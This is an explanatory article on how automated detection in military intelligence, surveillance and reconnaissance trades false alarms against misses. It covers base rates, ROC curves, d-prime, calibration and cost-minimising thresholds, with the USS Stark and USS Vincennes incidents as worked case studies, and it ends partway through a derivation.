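# False alarms and misses in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance: what each error costs and how to set automated detection

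## Two kinds of error in automated intelligence analysis

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the work of collecting and analysing information about an adversary or an area, often from aircraft, drones and satellites. Much of the analysis consists of searching imagery, video or reports for the few items that matter. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use software for part of that search. It picks out items likely to contain a target and passes them to an analyst. The software makes two kinds of error, false alarms, in which it reports a target that isn't there, and misses, in which it fails to report one that is. Adjusting it to produce fewer of one produces more of the other, so whoever sets it up has to decide how many of each to accept, based on how much harm each error does in the task at hand.

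### More imagery than analysts can look at

In the United States, the National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates the spy satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses the images. NGA analysts describe what is at a location, what has moved and what has changed since the last satellite pass. Markham (2026), the NGA's deputy director, told a House subcommittee that the agency has over 15,000 staff and that one of its web services delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025.

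Satellites collect more imagery than people can examine. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND Corporation study, quotes a 2017 estimate by Robert Cardillo, then the NGA's director, that analyzing by hand the commercial satellite imagery expected over the following twenty years would take eight million imagery analysts, roughly five hundred times the agency's present staff. The supply keeps growing. Scolese (2026), in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World’s Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, reported that the National Reconnaissance Office had added over 200 satellites in two years, and Bredenkamp (2026), the NGA's director, expects the agency's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

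The overload extends beyond images to intercepted communications. The National Security Agency, which collects them, also wants AI to help its analysts sift data, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster". But an analyst who follows a handful of human sources may not have too much to read, as Ish and colleagues point out.

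Attempts to automate the search go back to the Cold War. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) says that changes in weather, lighting or terrain easily caused errors in the target recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s. Deep learning worked better, and the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, brought it into daily use on drone video. Pierson, a former NGA director for analysis who wants much faster adoption, complains that analysts still do a great deal of scanning by hand. This is consistent with Markham's figure that automated tools do about 30 percent of the agency's basic analytic work.

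Yet even 30 percent produces a large volume of detections to sort. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of "millions of detects" a day and of using more AI to sift through them. In Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026), Bredenkamp says that AI handles the volume and the pattern recognition, while analysts work out what the finds mean. Such software is an automated aid, meaning that it gives its result to a person who makes the final decision.

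### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011), a chapter in a National Research Council volume on intelligence analysis, gives the example of a satellite image that may or may not show a mobile missile launcher. An automated system either flags the image or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

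| | Launcher in the image | No launcher in the image |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the image** | Hit | False alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Two rates describe how a detector performs. The hit rate is the share of launcher images that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of launcher-free images that it flags. These are shares of different groups, which often causes confusion. A false alarm rate of 5 percent means that the detector flags 5 percent of launcher-free images, not that 5 percent of its flags are wrong.

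Suppose 100 images in a batch of 10,000 show a launcher. The base rate, the share of examined items that contain a target, is then 1 percent. A detector with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent flags 90 of the images with a launcher and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 images without one. The analyst receives 585 flags, of which 90 are correct. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 15 percent.

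The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of images without an alarm that contain no launcher. Here it is 99.9 percent, since only 10 of the 9,415 images without an alarm contain one. An image drawn at random from the batch already has a 99 percent chance of containing no launcher. The absence of an alarm lowers the risk of a launcher from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, which is useful but less impressive than the 99.9 percent figure.

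Both predictive values change with the base rate, even if the detector stays the same. If half of the 10,000 images contained launchers, the same two rates would give a PPV of about 95 percent and an NPV of about 90 percent. Flags that an analyst learned to trust at a missile base full of launchers would be much less reliable over empty steppe.

(The vocabulary differs between fields. Machine-learning papers call the hit rate "recall" and the PPV "precision", and medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", a word that has another meaning in signal detection.)

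### How a score becomes a flag

Detection software commonly gives each image a score, say between 0 and 1, for the strength of the evidence that it shows a launcher. A launcher parked in open desert might score 0.97, a long lorry under trees 0.55 and a bare field 0.02. The system flags images that score at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst receives both the desert image and the lorry. Raising it to 0.9 excludes the lorry, along with any real launcher whose camouflage lowers its score to 0.7. Ish and colleagues call the threshold a "knob" and compare the two ends of its range to a perimeter alarm that goes off for every passing bird and one that fails to detect a real incursion.

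Reducing one kind of error increases the other because the scores overlap. Most images of a launcher score higher than most images without one, but some lorries look very like launchers from above, and some launchers are hard to make out. Where the scores overlap, no threshold can separate every launcher from every lorry. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also causes the detector to miss more launchers.

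The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. A strict threshold puts the detector at the lower left, with few false alarms and few hits, and a lenient one puts it at the upper right, with many of both. Pure guessing lies on the diagonal, because a system that flags 30 percent of images at random will flag 30 percent of the launchers and 30 percent of the empty fields. A useful detector's curve bows away from the diagonal towards the upper left corner. McClelland stresses that all points on a given curve represent equally good detection. The choice between them depends only on which error the user fears more.

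How far the curve bows is a matter of sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is how well a detector separates targets from background whatever its threshold. McClelland's formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For the detector above, that is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. If the scores of launcher images and empty images follow two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations, and it stays the same as the threshold moves. Guessing has a d′ of zero.

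Under that assumption, we can calculate how the same detector would perform on the same 10,000 images at a stricter and a more lenient threshold, and compare it with a better detector and a system that never flags anything.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | PPV | NPV | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ 2.9, strict threshold | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% | 99.73% | 98.74% |
| d′ 2.9, middle threshold | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 99.89% | 94.95% |
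| d′ 2.9, lenient threshold | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% | 99.97% | 80.18% |
| d′ 4.0, a better detector | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% | 99.95% | 98.96% |
| Never flags | 0 | 100 | 0 | none | 99.00% | 99.00% |

Moving from the strict to the middle threshold finds 17 more launchers but adds 396 false alarms, about 23 per launcher. Moving from the middle to the lenient threshold finds another 8 but adds 1,485 false alarms, about 186 per launcher. The last few launchers add by far the most false alarms each because they look most like background. Whether finding one more launcher justifies 186 wasted looks depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which the detector's d′ doesn't measure. Given estimates of those harms, one can calculate the best threshold.

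Compared with the old detector at its middle threshold, the better detector halves the misses and removes four fifths of the false alarms. Changing the old detector's threshold could not have reduced both errors. That requires a system that tells launchers from lorries more reliably, or pictures that make the difference easier to see. The simulations in *Monostatic Waveform-Domain Passive Radar for Detection and Localization* show the same effect in radar. As the signal grows stronger relative to the noise, the ROC curves move towards the upper left, so the radar detects more targets at the same false alarm level.

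All of these rates are estimates from test images, and the hit rate is hard to estimate precisely when targets are rare. A random test set of 1,000 images at a 1 percent base rate would contain about ten launchers, so detecting one more by chance would raise the measured hit rate by about ten percentage points. Ish and colleagues add that the test images may lack a vehicle model that the adversary already owns or fields later, a problem that a larger test set does not solve.

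### Why percentage correct misleads

The system that never flags anything has the highest score in the last column of the table, above even the better detector, although it finds no launchers. It scores 99 percent because 9,900 of the 10,000 images contain no launcher, and it is correct not to flag them.

Percentage correct depends on both the detector's quality and the base rate, and when targets are rare it depends mostly on the base rate. Ish and colleagues give the example of a missile warning system at a military base that is seldom attacked. The system's accuracy rises with each quiet hour in which the alarm correctly does not sound, and this can hide poor performance in the few minutes when the base is under attack. Percentage correct also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few commanders at that base would accept.

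Rarity also means that even a good detector can produce more false alarms than real finds, whichever measure is used to evaluate it. McClelland gives the example of a drug test with a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, used in a company where 2 percent of employees take drugs. Of 1,000 people tested, 68 test positive, but only 19 of them are users. McClelland considers such a test extraordinary, well beyond what radiologists achieve with mammograms. Hostile acts are rarer than drug use, so a system that looks for them will usually produce many false alarms for each real find. McClelland suggests using the theory to explain this to policymakers before they conclude from the false alarms that the system is broken.

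### From radar to scorecards for analysts

These measures are based on signal detection theory, which grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft by radar. That is why the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve has "receiver" in its name. The Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed the theory in the 1950s. Acoustics Today (2021) credits Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall with the mathematics of ideal detectors and Spike Tanner with applying it to human perception. Radiologists were using the theory by the early 1970s.

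McClelland proposed in 2011 that intelligence agencies use signal detection theory to measure the accuracy of their own judgments. In McClelland's account, the public knows American intelligence mainly by one miss, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one false alarm, Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Agencies get no credit for correctly raising no alarm. McClelland also suspects that each notorious error shifts people's thresholds toward the opposite error. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not judge an approaching Iraqi jet hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The idea is plausible, but McClelland offers it as speculation. Two incidents are too few to distinguish a shifted threshold from a chance mistake or from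 differences between the ships and their crews, which would take many judgments with known outcomes.

Keeping score of analysts' predictions would let researchers measure how well analysts distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, separately from whether they lean toward false alarms or misses. Analysts would state each prediction as a probability or a plain category, and researchers would later compare the predictions with events. This would add little work for analysts, but they would have to be less vague. In the unclassified National Intelligence Estimates that McClelland searched, "could" was far more common than the likelihood terms that the estimates themselves define, and nobody can score a prediction that something "could" happen as right or wrong. McClelland expects feedback alone to help, and cites Dutch weather forecasters whose accuracy improved markedly in the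 year after they first saw their scores.

Weather forecasters, as McClelland concedes, find out quickly whether it rained. An imagery analyst discovers a false alarm on opening the flagged image, if the picture is clear enough. Misses are harder to discover because nobody opens the images that contain them. In the batch of 10,000, at the middle threshold, an analyst who checked 500 of the unflagged images at random would more likely than not find no launcher, even though the unflagged images contain ten.

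## What each error costs in different intelligence tasks

The consequences of an error depend on what a person or another machine does after receiving a flag and doesn't do without one. A false alarm triggers that step needlessly, which wastes a minute of an analyst's time if the step is a second look at an image, but can kill everyone aboard an airliner if it is a missile launch.

A miss loses whatever acting on the detection would have gained or saved, and how much that is depends on what else happens. If another satellite finds the same launcher an hour later, the miss has delayed detection by an hour, but if the launcher fires during that hour, the miss may have led to the destruction of a town.

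Ish and colleagues also judge errors by their effect on the next step. Ideally, they would trace each error through the analysts who use the output, and the officials those analysts advise, to its effect on the country's security. That would require knowing what would have happened if officials had chosen differently. Netflix could perhaps link a better recommendation to revenue from subscribers who stay, but an intelligence agency has no comparable measure. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that stopping at the next step hides bottlenecks further along, such as a shortage of people to assess the launchers that the software finds.

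### Four functions of the software

Ish and colleagues divide the uses of AI in intelligence into four functions, according to what happens to the output.

Information prioritization means choosing which reports or images an analyst sees first. A false alarm wastes reading time, which an agency can measure. A miss leaves something useful unread, and Ish and colleagues doubt that anyone can defensibly quantify that loss. They count warning systems as information prioritization because a warning also directs someone's attention. However, a false warning may do much more harm than wasting reading time.

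Collection support means deciding where to point a camera, where to fly a drone or which lead to give a case officer. A false alarm wastes sensor time and may put a drone at risk. It can also cause a miss elsewhere, since a camera aimed at an empty barn cannot record the road. A miss can leave a permanent gap, because analysts can go back to an unread report but not to a picture that was never taken.

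In automated analysis, the software changes the material before anyone sees it, for example by translating and summarising an intercepted conversation. A false alarm might be a threat in the summary that no speaker made, and a miss might be a real threat that the summary leaves out. A reader who doesn't know the original language can't easily discover either error. Officials may then act on a false belief, and the harm from the error is the harm their action does. Ish and colleagues find no general way to estimate it. They suggest holding reports written entirely by software to the same standards as reports by human analysts.

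Evaluation support means judging the agency's own work, so errors affect which programmes grow and whom the agency promotes. Ish and colleagues imagine software that checks whether intelligence reports are objective, and penalties for analysts whose reports fail. A false alarm harms an analyst who did nothing wrong, while a miss lets a slanted report stand. Suppose that 2 percent of sound reports fail the check. Reviewers who sample 500 sound reports a year would wrongly fail ten, whereas software that reviews all 20,000 would wrongly fail 400. The appeals office would then have forty times as many cases and would decide some of them wrongly.

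One product can perform several functions. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a programme to forecast cyberattacks. Each warning directs an analyst to a threat, which is prioritization, and predicts when and how the attack will come, which is automated analysis. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time on an investigation, while a wrong prediction of how the attack will come could lead defenders to protect the wrong network.

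### Five tasks compared

Costs become clearer in particular tasks. The entries below describe typical cases, and circumstances can change any of them.

| Task and error | Who pays | How soon | Reversible? | Would a later check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cueing a second sensor:** false alarm | Other users of that sensor | Minutes | Yes, apart from what the sensor failed to see elsewhere | Yes, the second sensor is the check |
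| **Cueing a second sensor:** miss | Whoever the target threatens | Minutes to days | Only if the target stays or reappears | Rarely, as no sensor is looking |
| **Triaging reports:** false alarm | The analyst | Minutes | No, but the loss is small | Yes, on reading |
| **Triaging reports:** miss | Users of the finished analysis | Days to months | Often, as the report stays on file | Only if someone searches or samples the rejected reports |
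| **Warning of attack:** false alarm | People who stop work and take cover | At once | Mostly, when work resumes | Yes, when no attack comes |
| **Warning of attack:** miss | People under attack | Seconds to minutes | No | Usually too late |
| **Nominating a target for a strike:** false alarm | People at the site | Minutes to days | Until the strike, then never | Yes, if reviewers have separate evidence and enough time |
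| **Nominating a target for a strike:** miss | Whoever the target later attacks | Minutes to months | Yes, if the target stays in view and does not attack first | Yes, while someone keeps watching |
| **Counting forces over months:** false alarm | Those who pay for defences against forces that don't exist | Months to years | Yes, until someone acts on the estimate | Yes, with later images or other sources |
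| **Counting forces over months:** miss | Troops who meet a stronger enemy than they expected | Months to years | Yes, until someone acts on the estimate | Yes, with later images or other sources |

The two errors are hardest to compare in warning of attack. A company that uses software to place advertisements can state both in dollars, but Ish and colleagues point out that missile warning has no such common measure. A false alarm interrupts the work of a base, while a miss loses lives and equipment, and these harms are "not even in the same units". If 500 people take cover for half an hour, the base loses 250 working hours. One false alarm a day would take about 91,000 hours a year, or the work of some 45 full-time staff. A commander has to judge whether catching one more real attack justifies that lost time, because the detector's properties can't determine the answer.

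Counting forces is more forgiving, partly because analysts have longer to work. Ish and colleagues expect more tolerance for false alarms in strategic analysis, where there is time to corroborate the output. Another advantage is that a count can be right even if nobody knows which flags are wrong. Take the detector with a 90 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate, which flagged 585 of 10,000 images although only 100 showed a launcher. An analyst who simply counted flags would overestimate the force almost sixfold. An analyst who knew both rates could correct the total:

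estimated launcher images = (flags − false alarm rate × images) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

= (585 − 500) ÷ 0.85 = 100.

This correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the false alarm rate had risen by half a percentage point to 5.5 percent, perhaps because of snow, the detector would flag about 635 images and the same correction would give 158 launchers, which would look like a military build-up. A software update that lowered the threshold without the analysts being told would have the same effect. Waiting for more images wouldn't help, because the same bias would affect them.

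### One detection with two uses

Whether a false alarm or a miss does more harm can depend on the task, even when the detection is the same. Suppose software gives a shape under some trees in a satellite image a score of 0.6 and flags it to a drone crew watching a nearby road. The crew turn the camera towards the trees. If the shape is a lorry, they lose ten minutes of watching the road. If the software fails to flag a real launcher, the launcher may drive away or fire. A miss usually does much more harm at this point, so even a weak flag is worth following up.

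Ten minutes later an officer proposes a strike and cites the satellite detection in support. If the shape is a lorry, the strike kills the driver and anyone nearby. If it is a launcher and the officer holds back, the drone can keep watching it, and the mistake may cause only a delay. A false alarm is now usually the worse error, although if the launcher is raising a missile, waiting could kill more people than a mistaken strike. The score is still 0.6, and the evidence behind it is no better than when only ten minutes of video was at stake.

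The first use is safe because a check follows it. Of the 585 flags in the batch, 90 are launchers and 495 are not. Suppose drone crews check all 585, confirm 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly confirm 2 percent of the rest. About 86 launchers and 10 false targets then reach the strike list, so roughly one target in ten on the list is false.

Even that may be optimistic. The 495 false alarms are the objects that looked most like launchers from above, and some of them will also look like launchers on drone video. If the crews confirm 10 percent of them, the list will contain about 50 false targets, which is more than a third of its entries. The crews also never see the ten launchers that the software missed, so a strict check late in the process can remove false alarms but can't recover missed targets.

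It therefore makes sense to use a lenient threshold for moving the camera and a much stricter one for the strike, as long as people remember how uncertain the first detection was. They may forget if a detection with a score of 0.6 appears on the map as a launcher symbol with no number beside it. The crew may then see a launcher on the video partly because they expect one, and the officer may count the satellite image and the video as two independent sources. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, recommends that analysts learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors. In this case, that would mean knowing whether the training data included many lorries under trees.

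### USS Stark

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War show how much harm each error can do. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry into what followed, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a redacted copy of the findings.

An American radar plane was tracking an Iraqi Mirage fighter as it flew south over the Gulf, and another ship relayed the fighter's position to the Stark every few minutes. At about 8.15 pm the Stark's captain told the officer on watch in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew track contacts and control weapons, to watch the fighter closely. The Stark's own radar picked it up at about 9.01. Two minutes later, with the fighter 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard radio warning, but the officer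 said no and told the operator to wait.

At about 9.05 the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. It fired one missile at 9.07 and another a minute later. The officer noticed the turn only at about the time of the first launch, and the warnings went out too late. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, nobody relayed this to the officer. Both missiles hit at 9.09. The ship never fired a weapon, and 37 of its crew died.

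The sensors had detected the aircraft in good time, but the crew missed that it was about to attack. They assumed it would fly past and were getting ready to collect data for a routine report, although the captain had been briefed that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. If the aircraft had been harmless, the radio warning that the officer postponed at 9.03 would have taken only a few seconds.

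### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The ship's missiles hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after the ship first detected it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

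The airliner's transponder, which answers radio queries with a code, sent a civilian code throughout the flight, but an operator on the Vincennes briefly received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty found that the operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airport after the airliner had flown on, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and someone put that label on the large screen. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this.

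The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner did not reply. Some warnings went out on a military frequency and addressed an "Iranian fighter". Others went out on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening. An adviser wanted to shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but the captain held off. Then, in the last minute, an operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's recorded data show that it was climbing the whole time. The captain ordered the launch, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

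A brief signal that justified a closer look had become part of the case for firing. The reports that the aircraft was descending may not have been a separate check on that signal either. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that three other crew members supported the operator's reading but may not have reached it independently. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner's correct altitude and no military code from it. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if those data had been his only information.

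### Did the Stark make crews readier to fire?

Some of the evidence fits McClelland's conjecture that the attack on the Stark shifted commanders towards false alarms. Four days after the attack, The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported that American ships were on heightened alert, although an admiral said that the rules of engagement had not changed. The Navy did revise them later. Crowe wrote that the revised rules made clear that commanders need not wait for someone to shoot at them. (The old ones already contained the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack".)

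Fogarty also lists "the Stark incident" among sixteen factors on which the Vincennes captain's decision was mainly based. The captain's own list of reasons does not mention it in the version the U.S. Department of Defense published, but that version has one entry deleted. Another incident in the same inquiry suggests that at least one other ship also took an airliner for a possible threat. On 8 June 1988 the USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

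Other facts count against the conjecture, or at least offer different explanations. The captain of the USS Sides, some 18 miles from the Vincennes, followed the same airliner in the same tense waters and judged it no threat, although the airliner was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not fighting gunboats, which weakens the comparison. More important, the Vincennes had received warnings of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Both made a real attack more likely, so even a captain who had never heard of the Stark would have had good reason to act on weaker evidence.

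What the captain would have done with accurate reports also matters. A hostile fighter diving towards the ship would have met almost any captain's threshold for firing. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". Mistaken reports explain much of the shootdown if Crist is right. Crowe's view implies that the threshold was low enough for the captain to fire on an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer. That is closer to McClelland's account, but the gunfight or the new rules could have lowered the threshold as easily as the memory of the Stark.

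Shootdowns are too rare to show whether crews became readier to suspect harmless aircraft after the attack on USS Stark in May 1987, but radio warnings were much more common. Ships in the Gulf had to file a report whenever they warned an unidentified aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy inquiry, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week of July 1988. If warnings per flight rose sharply after the attack, crews had probably become more suspicious, but McClelland does not report this rate. Even a sharp rise would not show whether crews feared another such attack or were following new orders.

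### How blame distorts stated costs

The two crews faced very different consequences. The Stark's captain and weapons officer received reprimands and left the Navy (Los Angeles Times, *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*). The Navy let both resign without courts-martial, and Sharp's team believed the ship could have defended itself (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist sent the air warfare officer a letter of censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn. Carlucci said that the captain had "acted reasonably" and that a commanding officer's principal responsibility is to protect the ship (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*).

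The miss on the USS Stark killed 37 people and ended two naval careers, while the false alarm on the USS Vincennes killed 290 and brought no punishment. The difference in punishment may reflect how the crews behaved more than which error they made. The Stark's captain was in his cabin and key weapons posts were empty, whereas the Vincennes was in a gunfight and its captain had only minutes to decide. The Stark's dead were also American sailors, while those killed by the Vincennes were mostly foreign civilians. Still, another captain could easily conclude that it is safer to fire.

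One way to set a detector's threshold is to ask its users how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, but their answers will reflect the risk to their own careers. They may also give too little weight to people outside the organisation, such as the passengers on an airliner. Users are blamed only for misses that become known, so they may also give too little weight to a launcher that drove past unseen and never fired, even if finding it would have been very useful.

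McClelland describes the same pressure in intelligence agencies. In this account, terrorism analysts learned from the September 11 attacks that escaping blame for a miss matters much more than avoiding false alarms, and learned it again after someone tried to bomb a transatlantic flight on Christmas Day 2009. Weapons analysts learned the opposite from the mistaken judgment about Iraq's weapons, and may now hold back for fear of being accused of exaggerating. If this is right, two offices could disagree about which error is worse, and we could infer little from either view about how much harm each error does.

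Laboratory experiments show that people move their thresholds when the costs of errors change, but two famous cases can't show that intelligence agencies did the same. Poor evidence can also produce more false alarms, though without the extra hits that a lower threshold brings. The mistake about Iraq can't distinguish between these explanations because it was a single false alarm and provides no information about hits. The two cases also involved different questions and different evidence.

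Chance could also produce the pattern. If notorious errors were equally likely to be of either kind, a false alarm would follow a miss half the time, and both of McClelland's pairs would fit the pattern one time in four. The claim that different offices learned opposite lessons makes the idea even harder to test, because almost any later error would fit it. McClelland warns in the same chapter that a few isolated events are not enough to assess whether new methods of analysis work, and the warning applies here too.

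An agency can reduce the distortion by asking the people who use the detector only to describe what happens after each error, and to whom. They are well placed to do that, but someone who would not be blamed for either error should decide how much each harm counts.

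## The threshold that minimises expected cost

Once someone has decided how much harm each error does, a few lines of algebra give the threshold with the lowest expected cost, meaning the average harm per image over many images. For each image, the method compares the expected cost of flagging it with the expected cost of not flagging it.

### Deriving the rule

Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, in the same unit, and let correct outcomes cost nothing. Let q be the probability that an image shows a launcher, given its score.

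A flag is a mistake only if the image shows no launcher, which has probability 1 − q, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FA. Silence is a mistake only if the image does show one, so its expected cost is q × C_M. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − q) × C_FA < q × C_M.

Adding q × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < q × (C_FA + C_M). Dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule, which is to flag when

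q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the system should flag every image with more than a 1 in 101 chance of showing a launcher. For an image with a 2 percent chance, flagging costs an average of 0.98 false alarms and not flagging costs the equivalent of 2, so the system should flag it even though it almost certainly shows no launcher. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that is right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The threshold is higher when false alarms cost more than misses. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, so the threshold is 80 percent.

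Correct outcomes can be given a cost of zero, even though an analyst also spends a minute on a flag that turns out to be right. C_FA only has to measure how much worse a false alarm is than a correct silence, and C_M how much worse a miss is than a hit. If nobody could act on a detection, a miss would be no worse than a hit, so C_M would be zero and the system should never flag anything.

An official filling in these numbers can easily count the same harm twice. Suppose a launcher that nobody finds does 100 units of damage. If the official enters a cost of 100 for a miss and also a benefit of 100 for a hit, because it prevents the damage, the gap between them becomes 200 instead of 100, and the threshold comes out about half as high as it should be. Elkan found a related mistake in the cost table published with a set of German loan data. The table gave different costs for refusing an applicant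 who would have repaid and refusing one who would not, although the bank ends up with the same money either way.

### Separating the image from the base rate

The probability q combines what the image looks like with how common launchers are. To separate them, we need the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more often a given score occurs among launcher images than among the rest. If 6 percent of launcher images and 0.3 percent of the others score around 0.55, then L is 20 for that score. Bayes' rule links the two quantities:

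q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × L,

where p is the base rate. Both fractions are odds. At a base rate of 1 percent, the odds of a launcher before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99. A score with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 99, which is a probability of about 17 percent.

In terms of odds, the rule is to flag when q / (1 − q) is greater than C_FA / C_M. Substituting Bayes' rule and solving for L gives the second form, which is to flag when

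L > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_M].

A high β means a strict threshold. Rare targets raise β, and costly misses lower it. Both forms flag the same images. The first form omits the base rate because q already includes it, so anyone with a correct q should not adjust for it again.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to work that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published in 1954. They also point out that β is the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly from there would therefore add C_M / C_FA false alarms for each extra launcher found, and together those false alarms would cost as much as missing one launcher.

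People who can't name the cost of a miss can estimate it by choosing between results. With the detector whose d′ is 2.9, moving from the strict to the middle threshold added about 23 false alarms for each extra launcher detected, and moving from the middle to the lenient one added about 186. A commander who prefers the middle threshold to both others has in effect judged a miss to be as bad as somewhere between 23 and 186 false alarms.

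### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The first form of the rule needs q to be a real probability, and a score between 0 and 1 may not be one. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often a launcher is present, so that one in five of the images it scores at 0.2 show one. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold cannot guarantee error rates when the probabilities are overconfident.

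Suppose a detector gives each image in a group a score of 0.001, but 2 percent of the images show launchers. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the system should flag any image with a probability above 1/101 of showing a launcher, so it should flag the whole group. Because the score of 0.001 is below 1/101, it flags none of them and misses every launcher in the group.

Scores can also be wrong because the training images had a different base rate. Developers often include a much higher proportion of targets in training than the system will encounter in use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice in medicine. If half the training images showed launchers, the scores may be correct for a base rate of 50 percent and far too high for one of 1 percent. With a d′ of 2, a system that applied a threshold of 1/101 to those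 scores would flag about 9,000 of 10,000 images.

Elkan proves a formula that corrects the scores for a new base rate without retraining. It is equivalent to converting a score to odds, multiplying by the new odds of a launcher and dividing by the old ones. An image with a score of 0.9 at a base rate of 50 percent has odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1 percent its odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 percent. The correction is valid only if launchers and empty ground look the same as they did in training, so it won't help if it has snowed since then.

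Calibration matters most near the threshold. Flores and colleagues explain that a system makes the right decisions at a given threshold as long as images scored above it have a true probability above it, and images scored below it have a true probability below it. If the threshold is 1 percent, scoring an image at 60 percent when its true probability is 90 percent does no harm. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a system that gave every image in the batch a probability of 1 percent would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the images apart.

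If the scores rank images correctly but aren't probabilities, the developer can use a more direct method, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls thresholding. The developer tries many thresholds on labelled images, adds up the cost of the errors at each, and keeps the one with the lowest total. The labelled images must have the same base rate as operational images, or the developer must reweight them to match. They must also include enough launchers that the result doesn't depend on a few lucky detections.

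### Ten thousand images at three cost ratios

Consider again a batch of 10,000 images of which 100 show a launcher, this time with a weaker detector whose d′ is 2. Its scores follow two bell curves of equal width. Counting in standard deviations, the empty images centre on 0 and the launcher images on 2. For such curves, Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the relation

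ln β = d′ × c,

where c is the distance of the threshold above the midpoint between the peaks, which here is 1.

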